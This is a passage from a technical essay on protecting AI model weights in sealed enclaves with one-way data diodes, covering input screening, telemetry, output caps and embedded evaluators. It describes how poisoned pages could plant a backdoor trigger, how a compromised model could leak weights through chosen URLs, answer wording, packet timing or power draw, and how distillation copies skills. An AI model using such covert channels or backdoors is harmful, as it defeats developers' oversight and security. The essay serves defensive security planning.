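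How much this matters depends on the flaw. An outside attacker cannot log in to a machine behind an inward diode, and a flaw that lets an intruder read files is of little use when the link cannot carry them out. Flaws in the programs that read incoming files are more serious, because anyone who can get a file into the transfer can exploit them, if only for sabotage. It therefore makes sense to patch the receiving proxy and the scanners on the day a fix appears and let most other machines follow the weekly schedule.

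Installing updates immediately is also risky. In December 2022, as Guo and Tomlinson recount, attackers targeted the machine-learning library PyTorch through a malicious dependency named torchtriton. If an operator holds ordinary updates for a week or two, others have time to discover such a package first. A malicious package that gets in anyway can't send stolen data out over the diode, but it can still corrupt a training run.

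Firmware, the built-in software that runs below a device's operating system, is well suited to delivery through a diode. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators in a Weight Enclave to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The key for checking the signature is embedded in the chip at the factory, so the chip can check it without outside contact. They also ask companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

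Malicious firmware is dangerous because it can survive a reinstalled operating system or a new disk. A signature shows who issued the firmware but doesn't show that it is safe. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip should also block a return to earlier versions. Without live help from the manufacturer, it is prudent to install each update on a few machines first.

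Threat feeds are the easiest case. They are regularly updated lists of signs of known attacks, such as hashes of malicious files and internet addresses that attackers use. They are small enough to send repeatedly. Filigran's vendor post *OpenCTI (6.0.10+) in Air gap/diode environments* (2024) discusses running its threat-intelligence platform in such settings. The lists of addresses matter less in an enclave that can't reach the internet, but the file hashes are directly useful to the scanners.

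### Screening what comes in

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains the most detailed published rules for this stage. It requires both the staging area and a transfer mechanism that itself prevents anyone from bypassing the screening. It mentions one-way hardware only in a quoted NIST list of ways to control the flow of information.

Automated scanners must examine everything an AI model might read, including training data, test questions, prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio and video. They check for poisoned training data, jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions) and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them). Companies set their own thresholds, which are stricter for riskier material such as training data and infrastructure code.

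Files that a scanner flags or can't process go into quarantine. The draft's detailed rule requires human review only for these files, though its overview could be read as requiring it for all external data. A company can review just a sample of the quarantined files if the sample is large enough to show whether the scanners work.

People could review only a small fraction of the training data. Suppose the 15 trillion tokens come as 15 billion documents and the scanners flag one in a thousand. At a minute each, the 15 million flagged documents would occupy 125 people full-time for a year. A company could avoid most of this work by keeping nearly all flagged documents out of the cluster, losing about 0.1 percent of the dataset. It can't do that with software, because a single rejected file may stop a build, so reviewers' time is better spent on code.

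The company must also sign all code that enters a Weight Enclave, including the small programs that carry out individual mathematical operations, and the accelerators themselves must check the signature before running any of it. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an attacker who controls the host computer could combine approved operations into a program that leaks data. They suggest having firmware enforce an approved sequence, or grouping operations into larger units that are checked as a whole.

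They also want a record of which detector version screened each item, so that staff can scan it again when detectors improve. A diode makes this slightly awkward because the data is already inside. The simplest solution is to keep a copy of everything in the staging area, repeat the scan there, and send in a list of hashes to delete. But if the model has already trained on a bad document, deleting the file doesn't remove its influence. The company would have to retrain or go back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on it, and it can identify that checkpoint only if someone recorded when each shard entered training.

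### Malicious text that looks ordinary

Thiergart and colleagues say that screening cannot yet detect adversarial content robustly, and they list this problem among their draft's main open questions. They judge the best available defenses insufficient against sophisticated attackers and say that only breakthroughs would fully address the threat.

Poisoned training data is hard to detect partly because it need not contain anything a virus scanner would recognize. An attacker might publish pages that could pass for badly written tutorials, in which a certain phrase always precedes a certain kind of faulty code. The aim would be to give any model trained on them a backdoor, so that it writes faulty code whenever the phrase appears in its input.

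The large volume of data also helps the attacker. If 1,000 of the 15 billion documents are planted pages, then even if the scanners caught all of them, which real scanners would not, the quarantine would hold 15,000 flagged documents for each planted page. Reviewers would see almost nothing but false alarms and could easily miss the few real attacks.

Hashes and signatures don't help, because they show only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If the attacker altered the web page before the developer collected it, every later check will succeed.

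The diode doesn't protect against sabotage either, because sabotage needs no outward link. A backdoored model might give subtly wrong research results to the people who rely on it. Thiergart and colleagues are particularly concerned about models that do security engineering, because a successful attack on one could weaken the other defenses. If the enclave also has a capped outbound link, as in their design, the model's answers can carry the effects of the poisoning out through it. At the inward boundary, an operator can only choose sources carefully, keep records of them and assume that some bad material will get through.

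### Crawling, searching and reporting back

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. It can't work inside the enclave, because it has to send out a request for each page. The obvious substitute is a crawler outside the enclave with standing instructions on where to start, which links to follow, how often to return and what to ignore.

Sending crawled pages in over a one-way link works well whenever a page's content is enough to determine its value. The crawler needs only the pages it has already downloaded to follow links, so it can run for months without receiving anything from the enclave. It can also collect far more than the developer needs and leave the final selection to programs inside. If simple rules aren't enough to choose pages, a model can do it outside, since the SL5 draft allows lower-risk models to operate outside the Weight Enclaves.

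A crawler outside the cluster is a weaker substitute when the choice of documents depends on the protected model. A developer may want more examples of whatever the model currently gets wrong, and that information exists only inside the cluster, so someone has to bring out a new list. A list of ten thousand web addresses at 100 bytes each is 1 MB, which would take about five minutes to leave through a link capped at 5 percent of the illustrative model's weights a year, RAND's example. A compromised model could hide data in its choice of addresses, but even if every byte of a daily list were stolen data, the 200 GB compact copy would take about 550 years to leave (arithmetic). Smaller secrets, such as a password, could escape in a single list. An outside crawler with a weekly or monthly list is adequate for assembling and refreshing training data, but not for a system that chooses its next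 document from moment to moment.

Live search is the clearest case of this problem. A model that looks something up in the middle of an answer needs the result within seconds, but an inward diode blocks its query, and nobody outside can predict what the query will be. Guo and Tomlinson observe that AI training and services often rely on real-time streams and data from external sources. A diode can carry a stream that someone pushes inward, such as a news service or a feed of financial transactions, with almost no delay, and a system inside can learn from it continuously. A developer can also bring in a copy of a document collection for the model to search, which is enough for reference works and company files but not for a page that changed an hour ago or that nobody thought to copy. Agents that need to act on live websites raise harder problems, which are better discussed with agent training.

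Some data licenses require information to leave the enclave. A publisher might charge for each use of an article, or require confirmation that the developer has deleted it when the license ends. The articles and the deletion order can come in over a one-way link, but the usage count and the confirmation have to go out. A flat fee would remove the need for a count. If the publisher agrees, the developer could instead report what it sent into the enclave, since the sending side already has that record. Otherwise, an employee can compile a few pages of totals each month and carry them out after review. These workarounds fail if the license requires software to check in with the publisher's server every time it opens a file. The developer would then have to renegotiate the license or do without the data.

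## Can hardware health monitoring run outward only?

Hardware health monitoring can run outward only, since a machine can report its temperature without receiving a reply. An outward diode can carry this telemetry, but it breaks an inbound-only rule and gives an intruder a way to send out the weights. The raw telemetry of a large cluster needs a link fast enough to send out the illustrative model's weights in a few hours.

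### What the machines report

Accelerators report their temperature, power draw and errors. Their memory counts the faults it has corrected, and network links count transmission errors. The training program reports how many steps it has completed and its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. Separate sensors in the building track pumps, coolant and the electricity supply.

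Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the monitoring of a cluster of 504 accelerators in 63 servers, for which the company supplied the management software. Four small programs on each server made readings available, and a central program collected them every 30 seconds. The readings covered 751 quantities, from memory errors to storage response time, and totaled about 126 GB over 55 days.

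Such readings sometimes show a fault developing. One accelerator replaced 254 faulty rows of its memory with spare ones over those 55 days, slowly at first and then much faster. It never raised an error code, but its server eventually stopped detecting it, and engineers had to replace the accelerator.

### How often large runs fail

Most large training runs are synchronous: all the accelerators have to finish one step before any can start the next. A single failure can therefore stop thousands of machines. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that one training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of the other 419.

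More recent rates are similar. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later Meta training job. The last two columns of the table are calculated, assuming eight accelerators per server for the later Meta job.

| Cluster | Accelerators | Unplanned failures | Average gap | Gap at 100,000 accelerators |
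|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |
| Lablup | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 3.2 days | 23 minutes |

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 accelerators, nearly three times as often as their failure rate for the smaller job implies. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate, based on network links alone, that a job of that size would probably first fail in under half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average.

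If a restart takes 10 minutes and failures occur every 18 minutes, the cluster does useful work 44 percent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80 percent by restarting only the affected group of machines while the rest kept running. At such failure rates, software has to find the fault and restart the job, because a person would take too long.

Many faults are easy to find. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a system that identified 38,236 failures with clear error messages across all the company's training jobs in three months. It typically detected these within about a minute. Another 5,948 failures gave no clear signal, as when a job stopped making progress. One of these hangs took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand.

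Silent data corruption, in which an accelerator produces a wrong result without reporting an error, is even harder. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it and cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini. In the later Meta job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, after investigations that took several hours to several days.

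### Pushing and polling

A machine can send its readings across an outward diode if it pushes them, which means sending them on its own schedule. A monitoring program on the other side can't poll the machine for readings, because the request would have to come in through the diode.

Lablup's cluster uses polling, but some very large machines already push. The *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes the US supercomputer Summit, where each server's management controller sends out power and temperature readings every second. On another supercomputer, Polaris, monitoring software samples the accelerators every five seconds and forwards the readings to a database outside the machine, according to *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025).

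A monitoring system that pushes readings out may still need replies. If it sends readings over TCP, it will stall without acknowledgments. Other systems need a two-way exchange before they start. For example, NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence monitoring service uses a program on each server to stream readings to NVIDIA's cloud. Staff must first enroll that program with NVIDIA's servers, using a token described in the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. This enrollment would presumably fail behind an outward diode.

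A collector inside the boundary solves both problems:

1. The collector polls every machine over the internal network, where traffic can go both ways.
2. It stores the full readings inside the enclave.
3. It copies the readings that may leave, or a summary of them, into packets.
4. A sending proxy transmits the packets through the diode without waiting for acknowledgments.
5. A receiver outside stores them in an ordinary monitoring database, which engineers there can query as often as they like.

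Lost packets matter less here than in a software transfer, because a new temperature reading soon replaces the missing one. Alerts are an exception, so the collector should repeat each alert until someone fixes the fault.

Engineers outside the cluster see only what the collector already sends. During the Llama 3 run, Meta's engineers turned on more detailed tracing when they needed it by changing settings on the live system. With only an outward diode, engineers outside would have to ask someone inside to change those settings. They could send the instruction through a second, inward diode, but the two diodes would together form a two-way link.

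### How quickly telemetry could carry out the weights

If each of 100,000 accelerators sends 100 eight-byte readings a second, together they produce 640 megabits per second. A link that can carry this much telemetry can also carry the illustrative 2 TB model in about seven hours.

If each rack of 72 accelerators instead sends one 1 kB summary every minute, the cluster's total falls to about 185 kilobits per second, and the same theft would take 2.7 years. Both links are one-way and differ only in how much data they can carry.

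The table compares these examples with measured telemetry from real clusters, scaled up to 100,000 accelerators. All of its rates and times are calculated on the assumption that an intruder fills the whole link with stolen data.

| Telemetry | Rate for 100,000 accelerators | Time for all 2 TB | Time for 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 readings a second from each accelerator | 640 Mbit/s | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
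| Lablup's readings, uncompressed | 42 Mbit/s | 4.4 days | 11 hours |
| Summit's readings, compressed | 29 Mbit/s | 6.4 days | 15 hours |
| 1 kB per rack per minute | 185 kbit/s | 2.7 years | 100 days |
| 1 kB for the whole cluster per minute | 133 bit/s | 3,800 years | 380 years |

The Summit row uses a published rate of 1 megabyte per second. The same review gives a yearly total of 8.5 TB, which implies about a quarter of that rate. Even 8.5 TB a year, before any scaling, is enough for four copies of the illustrative model.

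*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) puts a server's compressed telemetry at 20 to 100 MB a day and calls this negligible beside more than 5 TB of local storage. At that rate, 12,500 servers would produce 250 GB to 1.25 TB a day, and a link sized for that volume could carry the illustrative model out of the cluster in two to eight days (arithmetic). Engineers may not think of telemetry as large because they usually compare it with the size of their disks, which is a fair comparison for storage.

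Detailed diagnostic data is even larger. Salpekar and colleagues use a tool that collects records from every accelerator at intervals of 5 to 20 seconds to find the one holding up the rest. The records are usually smaller than 1 MB per accelerator. At 1 MB each, one sweep of 100,000 accelerators would collect 100 GB, half the size of the compact copy. This kind of analysis has to stay inside the cluster.

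RAND's example limit on outward traffic is 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, or 25 kilobits per second for this model. Even the summaries from each rack would exceed that. Sending them once every eight minutes would bring them just under the limit but leave almost nothing for other outward traffic.

### Why the format matters

Inspection alone can't make a fast telemetry link safe, because the last digits of a real reading look random and so do stolen weights. A strict format leaves less room for stolen data. An eight-byte temperature field can hold 64 bits, but a whole number of degrees from 0 to 127 needs only seven. Rounding readings and fixing their ranges removes most of the space where data could be hidden, and engineers lose little. Compression can make inspection harder, since compressed data also looks random.

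Packets should also have a fixed size and leave at fixed times, whether or not anything is wrong. Otherwise an intruder could send information through their length or timing. An intruder who controls the collector can make it ignore the required format, so a separate device at the boundary should check the packets, and hardware should cap the rate. In addition to their cap, Thiergart and colleagues recommend monitoring for hidden data and unusual traffic patterns.

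A short, fixed summary may omit important readings, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. Lablup analyzed ten accelerator failures and found that no single reading consistently stood out. Even two failures of the same kind on the same server showed up most strongly in different readings.

The common causes of failure also change. Faults in devices on the PCIe bus, which connects components within a server, were negligible in an earlier version of Meta's training setup but later caused 18 percent of interruptions. A summary designed for the earlier version could easily have left them out. Outside engineers can use a summary to see that a cluster is unhealthy, but they will often need the full readings to find out why.

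Operators of data centers in orbit would face a similar limit, because their links to the ground are slow. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that each megawatt of computers would produce 35 to 690 GB of health data a day. It proposes keeping the full record on board for a limited time and sending down summaries, plus short excerpts when something happens. For an enclave, the excerpts would also need a size limit, because an intruder could trigger false alarms to send more data.

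### Keeping the monitoring inside

An operator who wants a strict inbound-only boundary can move the monitoring inside it, including the database, the alerts and the software that restarts failed jobs. Staff then read the results on screens there.

The software that restarts training is particularly well suited to being moved inside the enclave. It has to load a checkpoint, which contains the weights, so it belongs there anyway. It can also do most of its work without human help. During the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, Meta's engineers had to make significant interventions only three times. Wan and colleagues report that their automated system kept a three-month job on 9,600 accelerators doing useful work 97 percent of the time.

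The diagnosis can also be local. Salpekar and colleagues tested their tool on about 1,500 failures they had caused deliberately, and it identified the faulty server in 97.8 percent of them. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even for jobs on 32,000 accelerators.

Some failures need little diagnosis. *Leto* (2026) cites figures from 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a separate study on 256 accelerators, doing so resolved 73 percent.

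Lablup's results are less encouraging. Automatic restarts resumed training in only 4 of 12 episodes (33 percent), though manual recovery did worse, at 12.5 percent. The job needed 60 working servers and the cluster had only three spares, so some restarts failed repeatedly because fewer than 60 servers were available. Software can't fix a shortage of working machines, so an enclave needs spare servers and technicians on site.

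It also needs people to watch the screens at all hours. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected systems. That takes at least nine people working 40 hours a week (336 hours ÷ 40 = 8.4), not counting cover for holidays and illness.

In this design, these people don't all have to work beside the accelerators. The wider SL5 Network can include a protected office in another city, and telemetry could reach that office from the Weight Enclave over the capped link. The telemetry would stay inside the outer boundary but would still use part of the enclave's outbound allowance.

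### What engineers outside would lose

The main loss is that several organizations can no longer examine a problem together. Five organizations, including the model's developer and the suppliers of the accelerators and storage, shared the readings from Lablup's cluster. Their first training run on 60 servers took more than eight hours to start. The application's logs showed only a delay, and each server's storage traffic looked normal.

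The teams compared readings from every part of the system and found that the servers were together sending the storage system a very large number of small, scattered requests. After changes to both the training files and the storage, startup took less than eight minutes.

A test cluster outside the enclave might not have helped, because the problem never appeared in tests on two to four servers. If monitoring data could not leave the enclave, the storage company's engineers would have to go in, or staff would have to review selected readings and carry them out. Sending fault records to manufacturers raises further problems that fall under remote support.

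Manufacturers would also lose the chance to compare machines across many customers. A fault that appears once in one enclave may look like a random failure, while the same fault in ten clusters suggests a defective batch. The operator can bring in other customers' findings through an inward diode, but those findings won't include the operator's own cases.

Investigating silent data corruption may require the weights themselves, and under any design that protects the weights, that work has to happen inside the cluster. Outside engineers would therefore lose less from a one-way link than one might expect. Salpekar and colleagues traced one case to 32 neighboring parameters, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly jumped to enormous values. They also look for faulty machines by repeating the same training steps and comparing the resulting checkpoints.

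### Readings from the building

Facility readings are easier to let out, because many come from equipment that never handles the weights. Electricity meters, chillers, pumps and room thermometers can sit on a separate network, and the grid operator or a cooling contractor can receive their data without a connection to the enclave. Temperatures reported by the accelerators or their servers are harder to let out, because an intruder who controls those machines can change the numbers directly.

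Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) describes data diode products that let readings pass from a building's control network to an office network but allow nothing back. These products are meant to protect pumps and power equipment from hostile commands, so keeping the readings secret matters less. Their use shows that outward telemetry is practical, but it offers less evidence about whether an outward link is safe when the main concern is data theft.

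Uptime's example user is a global company that rents out data center space. The company is still exploring whether diodes could help it see spare power and cooling at all its sites and move AI work accordingly. Moving the work would require a separate channel for commands.

Facility readings can still reveal something about the computers' activity, because heavy computation draws more power. During the Llama 3 training run, tens of thousands of accelerators sometimes started or stopped together, which changed the data center's power demand by tens of megawatts. Such changes reveal when training pauses, and an intruder could in principle create smaller ones to send a signal.

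However, a meter reading can carry very little data. If 1,000 meters each report one four-byte number a minute, they send 533 bits per second in total. Even if every bit were stolen data, sending out the illustrative model would take about 950 years, and sending out the compact copy would take about 95 years (arithmetic).

Someone who measured the power line directly wouldn't be limited by the meters' reporting rate. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from MIRI, a US research organization concerned with AI risk, considers power lines and cooling water among the physical routes by which data might escape. It argues that defenses become much cheaper if they may let through a few kilobits per second, a rate at which even the compact copy would take years to leave. The SL5 draft requires power-conditioning equipment to prevent analysis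 of the power line, but leaves open how to isolate power and cooling systems that several protected areas share.

Cooling control is harder to separate from the accelerators than cooling measurement is. In a March 2026 pilot, a control system from the company Phaidra adjusted the cooling before the heat arrived, which reduced sudden temperature rises in accelerators by 75 to 80 percent. Uptime Institute thinks such a system probably needs a continuous two-way connection between the racks' power equipment and the cooling controller, with a response in under ten seconds. The operator could put the controller inside the boundary so that this traffic never crosses it, or accept slower cooling that reacts only to the water's temperature.

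## Can model outputs leave when the weights must not?

Some model outputs can leave safely, because a link just fast enough for them would take centuries to carry the weights. Other outputs are larger than the weights. No output can leave through an inward diode, so an operator who wants results outside the enclave needs an outward channel or people to carry them out by hand. The operator can keep telemetry inside to avoid this problem, but the purpose of running the model is to get its answers.

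### From a test score to a training set

The largest output in the table is 3 trillion times the size of the smallest. The quantities are hypothetical, and the other figures are calculated. A line of test results takes 100 bytes, a transcript runs to 10,000 tokens, and the model gives users 10 million answers a day of 500 tokens each. Text takes 4 bytes per token. The last column uses a rate of 25 kilobits per second, which would transfer 5 percent of the illustrative model's weights in a year, RAND's example limit.

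| Output | Size | Compared with the 2 TB of weights | Time at 25 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark score | 100 bytes | 1 part in 20 billion | 0.03 seconds |
| Results for 10,000 test questions | 1 MB | 1 part in 2 million | 5 minutes |
| 10,000 full transcripts | 400 MB | 1 part in 5,000 | 35 hours |
| A month of served answers | 600 GB | 30% | 6 years |
| A synthetic training set | 4 TB | 2 times | 40 years |
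| Token probabilities for the same set | 300 TB | 150 times | 3,000 years |

A synthetic training set is text that one model generates for training another. The set in the table has a trillion tokens. Developers also use such sets for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. This can work better if the developer records the larger model's candidates for each token, with their probabilities, as well as the token it produced. Storing 50 candidates per token, with 4 bytes to identify each and 2 for its probability, takes 300 bytes per token, or 300 TB for the whole set.

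Transcripts are the hardest to classify. An agent may work on a task for hours, and its transcript could easily be a hundred times longer than the ones in the table. Ten thousand such transcripts would take up 40 GB, which is small compared with the weights but would take nearly five months to send at this rate.

### When the SL5 premise holds

The cap on outbound data in the SL5 draft works only if the protected model is "substantially larger" than the outputs that have to leave. Where it isn't, Thiergart and colleagues require alternative controls.

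The size of the weights is best compared with the total output over a period, because an intruder can keep stealing for as long as the link stays open. If legitimate outputs total V bytes a year, the cap must allow at least that much. An intruder who takes over the whole link can therefore copy W bytes of weights in W/V years. The table applies this formula to four kinds of output (all figures are calculated).

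| Legitimate outputs | Volume per year | Time to copy 2 TB | Time to copy the 200 GB compact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results, 1 MB a day | 365 MB | 5,500 years | 550 years |
| One synthetic training set | 4 TB | 6 months | 18 days |
| Served answers, 10 million a day | 7.3 TB | 100 days | 10 days |
| One set of token probabilities | 300 TB | 2.4 days | 6 hours |

Scores and tables of results easily satisfy the premise. Bulk synthetic data does not, and token probabilities fall so far short that a cap would be pointless. Whether served answers satisfy it depends on the number of users, since a service with a thousandth of these users would produce only 7.3 GB a year.

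The draft's suggestions can shrink outputs a great deal. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, removing the reasoning cuts the volume by 90 percent. Reporting only the average result for 10,000 questions cuts it much further. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that a protected model could write only the outline of an experiment, perhaps a few pages, and leave less capable models outside the enclave to carry it out.

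These reductions often leave out what an investigator would want. An average hides the one dangerous answer in 10,000, and the omitted reasoning text may show why a model gave it. The operator can store the full record inside and let staff there search it.

Nobody can shrink a synthetic training set this way, because the buyer or the next training run needs the text itself. The draft does not list alternative controls for such cases, but it requires any transfer above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that could serve as one such control. It would record a cluster's traffic for later checking and remove places in outgoing data where someone could hide information.

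### Serving customers through a narrow link

The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible systems, so its designers did not need to provide for sending model answers to customers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* covers the harder case, where those answers must leave. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, published the post before GPT-5 came out. Redwood's expectations about how people would use models are therefore old, but the method does not depend on them.

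Redwood expected the most capable models to process at most 100 times as much text as they trained on, and perhaps less than they trained on. A developer that expected to run such a model on vastly more text than it trained on would usually gain by spending more on training to get a better model. Much of the text processed would be prompts, which only have to travel inward. Cheaper models are a worse case because developers build them to run in large volumes.

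The answers can also be compressed, using a weaker model that the developer can afford to lose:

1. A data center outside the boundary receives a customer's prompt and sends it in, along with a random seed, a number that fixes the outcome of any random choices.
2. The strong model inside writes an answer.
3. A copy of the weak model, also inside, predicts each token of that answer. Tokens it finds likely get very short codes, and surprising ones get longer codes.
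4. Only the codes leave.
5. An identical weak model outside uses the codes and the seed to reconstruct the answer and sends it to the customer.

Redwood thought this might reduce answers to 0.1 bits per token, but stressed that it was very unsure. The 600 GB of monthly answers in the first table would then shrink to 1.9 GB, which would cross at 25 kilobits per second in about a week (calculated here, ignoring addresses and other overhead). At 1 bit per token, a month's answers would take more than a month to cross, so the design depends on how many bits each token needs, which a developer would have to measure with its own models.

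The cap could still help even if legitimate answers used more bandwidth than a full copy of the weights would, because an intruder can't easily use all of it. If stolen data replaced the codes, the outer data center would reconstruct nonsense and customers would complain. An intruder could instead hide data in slight changes to the wording of real answers, but Redwood expected this to be slow if the changes had to go unnoticed. The operator could also keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't change the model's behavior, so that pieces stolen in different weeks would not fit together.

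An intruder who can't copy the model might still run it in place. Redwood considered this a serious problem, but much less bad than losing the weights. It gave the method a 25 percent chance of cheaply preventing theft that doesn't involve a physical break-in, and a 60 percent chance of being at least a useful line of defense.

### RAND's inference data center

RAND has since proposed SL5 data centers built only to run models that have finished training, according to the public summary of its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026). A site that never trains models needs no stream of new datasets and can run the same software for long periods, which removes much of the traffic that complicates a general-purpose cluster.

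The design divides the system into strictly separated partitions and uses one-way diodes. Formally verified protocols govern exchanges between domains, which RAND calls realms. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has stated properties, such as never passing on a message in the wrong format. RAND wants to protect the algorithms and users' data as well as the weights.

RAND's summary does not give the direction of each diode or explain how prompts enter and answers leave. One arrangement that fits the description would have three partitions. The first would receive prompts through an inward diode and check their format, the second would run the model, and the third would release answers through an outward diode. Nobody could send commands in through the exit or take weights out through the entrance. The exit would still need an outbound cap, like any outward diode.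 A formal proof could establish that only correctly formatted answers get through, but a correctly formatted answer can still hide data in its wording.

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also considers them possible today with proven technology, which is more optimistic than its 2024 view that nobody could yet achieve SL5. But it recommends starting with detailed design and prototyping, so the claim still has to be demonstrated in a working center.

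In a set of slides titled *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) worked out the requirements for an AI data center that could withstand a hostile state. They chose intermittent service that tolerates delays, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and as few people on site as possible. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited potential. A government analyst who needs a long report summarized could probably accept these restrictions, but a company selling a chat assistant could not.

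### Sending results out or bringing evaluators in

Independent evaluators, like customers, are outsiders who need a model's answers. They check whether the model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they typically give it questions or scenarios and analyze its responses.

The least data leaves when the test is both run and graded inside the enclave. The evaluator sends the questions and a grading program in through a diode, and only the score comes out. An evaluator who wants to keep the answer key secret can have the model's answers sent out for grading instead, and 10,000 multiple-choice answers take up only 10 kB. Either way, the evaluator has to trust the developer to test the right model under the agreed conditions.

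A score may also reveal little. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Evaluators therefore want transcripts and the chance to try new questions when an answer looks odd. Incident investigations proposed by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, would also include interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

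Some evaluations are impractical to run from outside because they examine the model's internal calculations. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which passes on 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token. Each token then produces 3.2 MB of data, so 625,000 tokens, roughly the length of a few long novels, produce 2 TB (arithmetic). An evaluator who needs this data has to work where the model runs.

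Relocating the evaluators solves the bandwidth problem because only their report has to leave. The leading developers have begun to accept something like this, although mainly for reasons of public trust. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide notes that Accenture already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have such ties.

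Six METR employees followed in October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, exchanges with lawyers and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. Other evaluators have less access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that groups in the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

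OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess, among other things, whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

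A cap on outbound data can't stop secrets from leaving in the evaluators' reports, because the reports are so small. A 1 MB report would cross the 25 kilobit-per-second link in about five minutes, and a few sentences in it might be worth stealing. A description of a new training method, for example, might fit on a single page, so someone has to judge the content of the reports.

That gives developers a reason to want control over publication, and evaluators a reason to resist it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks in which the companies worried that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information a company considers secret can overlap with what is needed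 to judge a model's risk. A security review at the enclave's exit could be used to suppress an unwelcome finding, so the rule that evaluators may disclose redactions is very important.

None of these arrangements shows that embedded evaluation would work in an SL5-style enclave. METR's team uses Anthropic laptops and internal tools, which is easier than working in a sealed building. Under the SL5 draft, an evaluator without the highest of five clearance levels would need a constant escort in any area with access to the protected network. Evaluators could send prompts from an office on the wider SL5 Network, but a program that read the weights directly would have to be tested and signed before it ran. An evaluator with a new test might have to wait days to run it.

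### How answers can transfer ability

Even if served answers and synthetic data contain no hidden copy of the weights, someone can use them to train another model to do much of what the original can. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that need protection, partly for this reason.

In distillation, the larger model is the teacher and the smaller one the student. The teacher answers a large number of prompts, and the student is trained to predict those answers one token at a time, with its weights adjusted to make the teacher's choices more likely. The student ends up with different weights from the teacher, and perhaps a different architecture, but behaves increasingly like it on the kinds of prompts in the training data.

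Token probabilities make each example more informative. The student trains to reduce this quantity:

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to candidate token i, qᵢ is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all candidates. For a given teacher, L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives Canberra 95 percent and Sydney 3 percent. A student trained only on the text learns that Canberra came next, while one trained on the probabilities also learns that Sydney is a much more plausible mistake than Paris.

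Distillation for some purposes needs far fewer than a trillion tokens. A million worked solutions of 2,000 tokens each take up 8 GB. At 25 kilobits per second, they could leave in about 30 days, while the weights would need 20 years (both calculated). A student trained on them would probably be worse than the teacher overall, but might come close on a narrow skill such as a particular kind of programming. A cap that makes it impractical to steal the weights can therefore still allow an attacker to copy a valuable skill.

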